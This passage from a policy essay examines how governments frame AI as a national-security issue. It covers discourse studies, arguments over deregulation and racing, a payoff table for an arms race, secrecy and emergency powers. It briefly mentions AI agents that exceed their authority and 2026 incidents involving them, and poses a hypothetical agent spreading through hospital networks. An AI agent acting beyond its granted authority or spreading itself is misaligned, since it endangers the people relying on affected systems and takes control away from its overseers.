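Lutnick's order fits the theory badly for the opposite reason. He took an exceptional measure before he had persuaded any public audience, and members of Congress had to write to him afterwards to ask for his evidence. Officials may not need to convince many people before they use broad powers that a law already gives them.

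### What studies of official language have found

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) distinguish talk of threats, which justifies exceptional action against an enemy, from talk of risks, which justifies precautions and steady management. Burnham's statement belongs mostly in the second group because he described a grave danger but named no enemy, and his remedies were precautions.

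Researchers analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and labelled passages with 30 codes such as "regulation" and "militarization". Regulation accounted for about 20% of the labels in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order and militarisation for less than 2%. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for about 3% and militarisation for nearly 11%. The commission mentioned China 696 times.

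Security bodies therefore described AI more as a contest with an enemy, which is unsurprising given their job. Most of the threat-based texts dated from Donald Trump's first term, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had too few texts to separate the effect of the president from that of the institution. Their method also measures only how officials wrote, so it cannot show whether anyone believed them.

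*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. It uses a computer to record which words appear within overlapping 15-word windows around "safety", or around the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. A score of zero means that two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of one means that they appear only together. The last column of the table gives a rough count of a word's uses, calculated by dividing the number of windows by 15 because each use falls within about 15 of them.

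| Texts | Word most closely linked to "safety" | Score | Approximate uses of that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.52 | 65 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 1 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 9 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things. In their account, EU officials ask whether a product is fit to sell, American officials whether a system performs reliably, and Chinese officials whether a service could disturb social order. Guo and Zhang argue that this difference makes cooperation harder than a simple disagreement over values would.

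The European result is based on many uses of "health" and is consistent with the EU's long-standing product safety law. The American result seems to be based on a single use of "robustness", so it is weak evidence of how a whole government thinks. Governments that mean different things by their terms may still reach some practical agreements, such as the US-China channel for AI incidents.

Official texts are also a poor guide to what governments do. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union, notes that such documents are often aspirational and may promise more than a government can soon deliver. Governments also talk about AI in terms other than security. One of the study's four measures was how strongly each document presented AI as a way to develop the economy.

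### Money, expertise and speed

Supporters of a security approach argue that some AI dangers are too serious for ordinary policy. A health regulator can't read intelligence about a hostile state's hackers, and a new law may take years to pass. Security agencies already have people who can handle secrets, test attacks and work through the night. Ministers also find it easier to defend spending on national security than on a technical problem few voters have heard of.

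Britain's AI Security Institute gives this argument some support. At the end of 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, and its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Few regulators could assemble such a team or match its tests of AI hacking.

Britain's AI institute existed for more than a year before ministers put "security" in its name, and in 2023 the government already claimed to invest more in the safety of advanced AI than any other country. In the United States, where officials had long described AI as a security matter, Congress gave the civilian testing centre far less money. The label may help ministers raise money, but it doesn't guarantee that they will spend it on testing.

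Speed has a drawback too, since Lutnick's quick order also cut off customers who posed no obvious danger.

### When safety becomes a race

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, argues that politicians and companies use national security as a reason not to regulate AI. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters had warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without "European-style regulations".

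Companies made similar arguments. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that state rules could weaken national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri finds a looser version of this reasoning in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, though they kept security assessments and strict rules on content.

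Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to stay ahead in AI makes sense only if a country's lead lasts, the rules would slow innovation substantially, and the lead makes the country safer overall. He doubts all three. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a rival catches up that quickly, a government that gives up safety rules loses years of protection and gains a lead of only a few months.

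The best reply is that a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development, because the leader might then pull further ahead. A gap in general performance also doesn't show who leads in hacking or weapons design. But weak safety rules would also be most dangerous if AI began to improve itself.

Abiri's other evidence is less decisive. Much of the research he relies on to show that regulation can encourage innovation concerns environmental rules, such as those on car exhausts, and its findings may not apply to AI. He also warns that deregulation would give everyone the ability to make biological weapons, which goes well beyond what laboratory trials have shown.

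Abiri is right that rivalry makes deregulation easier to defend, but security language has also led to restrictions. Biden cited security when he required developers to share their test results, and Lutnick cited it to stop a product. The companies' arguments have changed too. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries. By September 2026 he was asking the industry to moderate its pace, and OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

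### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that AI developers and their allies are replacing the strict standards of safety engineering with vaguer ones of their own. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism". They are mainly concerned with military AI and essential infrastructure, where a failure can kill people.

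They contrast today's practice with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped to found the study of nuclear risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life, though his design target was far lower. He believed that in a democracy, engineers should estimate a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it.

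AI companies now both estimate the risks of their models and decide which risks are acceptable. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology describes how much help a model might give someone trying to create a biological threat, but it doesn't state how many extra deaths would be acceptable. If a new model added a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year. A company's engineers might be able to estimate that number, but nobody elected them to decide whether the model's benefits justify the risk.

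A developer could reply that a nuclear reactor has one purpose and parts that engineers can test, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. No one has enough data to calculate how many deaths such a model would cause each year, so testers have to look for dangerous abilities instead. This is a good reason to test abilities as well as set limits on harm, but it doesn't justify lower standards for a model installed in a power station or a weapon, where engineers know what it has to do.

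Khlaaf and West worry about the kind of reasoning behind Pete Hegseth's preference for speed in military AI. Their criticism applies less to the British institute, whose directors were frank with Burnham about the limits of current safety techniques.

### Bias, work and civil liberties

People who already suffer harm from AI may gain little from a security approach. A recruitment program that unfairly rejects a woman does not threaten the survival of the state, so her problem stays in ordinary politics and has to compete for attention with dangers that ministers call catastrophic. Muller (2025) observes in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* that AI and cybersecurity are increasingly merging in British policy discussions. If officials discuss AI mainly with cybersecurity specialists, they are likely to hear less about discrimination or lost jobs.

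Britain's decision to remove bias and freedom of speech from the AI Security Institute's work supports this concern. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, also objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI, even though the models have security weaknesses. Treating AI as a security problem could therefore lead a government to rely more on a technology it considers dangerous.

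Ministers can reply that other regulators still enforce discrimination law. To settle this, researchers would need to compare the staff, money and cases devoted to discrimination before and after governments adopted security language, which no study described here has done.

Treating AI as a security problem could endanger civil liberties. A government that wanted to stop anyone from building a dangerous model might monitor what people do on their computers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe mass surveillance as an extreme result of securitisation, and Chen Yixin's account of hostile rumours shows how a security ministry can treat political speech as an attack. Courts and newspapers in democracies can resist this, but they do so poorly when the evidence is secret.

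### Companies whose products look powerful

When a company warns that its model could break into a bank, it is also advertising the model. The warning suggests to investors that the company is ahead, and to governments that they need its help. Technology firms have used this argument before. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri cites, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

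Commercial interest gives officials a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The British institute and METR have confirmed some of the companies' warnings, and the breach of Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI. Lutnick's order showed that a company can lose its newest product if a government believes the product is too dangerous.

However, independent testers have some ties to the industry. Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their knowledge of how frontier models work improves their tests, but they may share some of their former colleagues' assumptions. Governments can reduce this problem by hiring some testers from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

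### Are governments still understating the danger?

Some scientists and campaigners think governments are still too calm. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement signed by leading researchers and company heads that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that unsafe AI could bring catastrophe within our lifetimes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call such appeals "macrosecuritisation" because the aim is to protect humanity as a whole, not only one country.

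A quarter of the American security practitioners surveyed in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. No airline would fly a plane with that chance of crashing. If the danger is that great, a Cabinet committee and a voluntary accord are a weak response.

This comparison is flawed because engineers can estimate a plane's safety from millions of flights, whereas the practitioners were giving personal judgements about something that has never happened. A government that took drastic action on every danger that some experts consider 10% likely would also do a lot of harm by mistake. Public evidence of a lasting loss of control remains weak.

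British officials did understate a smaller danger, though, when they omitted agents that exceed their authority from their main analysis of AI in 2025. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to take warnings about agents more seriously, even for someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely.

### Does secrecy help or prevent correction?

Supporters and critics disagree most sharply about secrecy. If a government publishes the details of a successful test attack, criminals may learn how to repeat it. Secrecy can also help officials discover problems, because a company may tell an intelligence agency things it would never make public.

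Treating AI as a security problem makes wrong decisions harder to correct. Outside experts could question the June order because Anthropic, unlike the Commerce Department, published its evidence. Without that evidence, few people could have judged whether the order made sense.

Cybersecurity researchers often protect users by keeping a software flaw secret for about 90 days while the company fixes it, and then publishing it. AI testers could do the same for a weakness that a developer can repair. This would work less well for a dangerous ability that remains after the repair, so a committee of legislators with security clearances might have to check those cases instead.

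### Can rivals accept shared limits?

Countries may race even when all of them would prefer to be careful. The invented numbers below show how well one country does under each combination of choices, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is careful** | 3 | 1 |
| **Country races** | 4 | 2 |

The country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2, although each could have had 3 if neither had raced. President Trump's position resembles this, since he expects China to continue whether or not the United States slows down.

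The result changes if racing is dangerous for the country that does it. Suppose the risk of losing control of its own systems cuts the benefit of racing alone from 4 to 2. A country then has no reason to race unless it suspects its rival of racing, so each government needs some way to check on the other. Much of the disagreement about a race therefore comes from different views of how dangerous one's own country's AI is and whether cheating would be discovered.

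Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national security concerns can lead countries to accept shared limits. A government that makes companies screen orders for dangerous DNA protects other countries as well as its own. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and countries later agreed to ban them. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing the ban, which had no inspectors to check compliance.

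Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) notes that governments liked the informality of the summits that followed the Bletchley Declaration, which had required little of them. A binding limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because a government can't count the experiments inside a rival's data centre as easily as it can count missiles. The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents requires less of both sides and may be a better place to start.

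### What ordinary regulation could do

Governments can adopt many proposed safeguards without treating AI as an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the duty in Biden's order to report training and test results is normal practice in industries such as medicines and aviation. Parliament or Congress could also require developers to keep records, admit inspectors and report near misses. Such laws take longer to pass, but companies can plan for them, courts can review them and a president can't revoke them alone.

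Such laws could also cover harms that security agencies tend to neglect, such as a hospital's dependence on one AI supplier. Officials would not have to prove that the danger threatened the state's survival.

Ordinary regulation is weakest when something is already going wrong. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, a government could not wait months for a new law before ordering a data centre to disconnect the agent. Legislators can prepare by writing limited emergency powers in advance. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, ministers can make temporary regulations in an emergency. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones.

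An AI law could set similar limits on orders to stop a model. It could specify which official may give the order, what evidence that official must show a judge or committee, and when the order ends.
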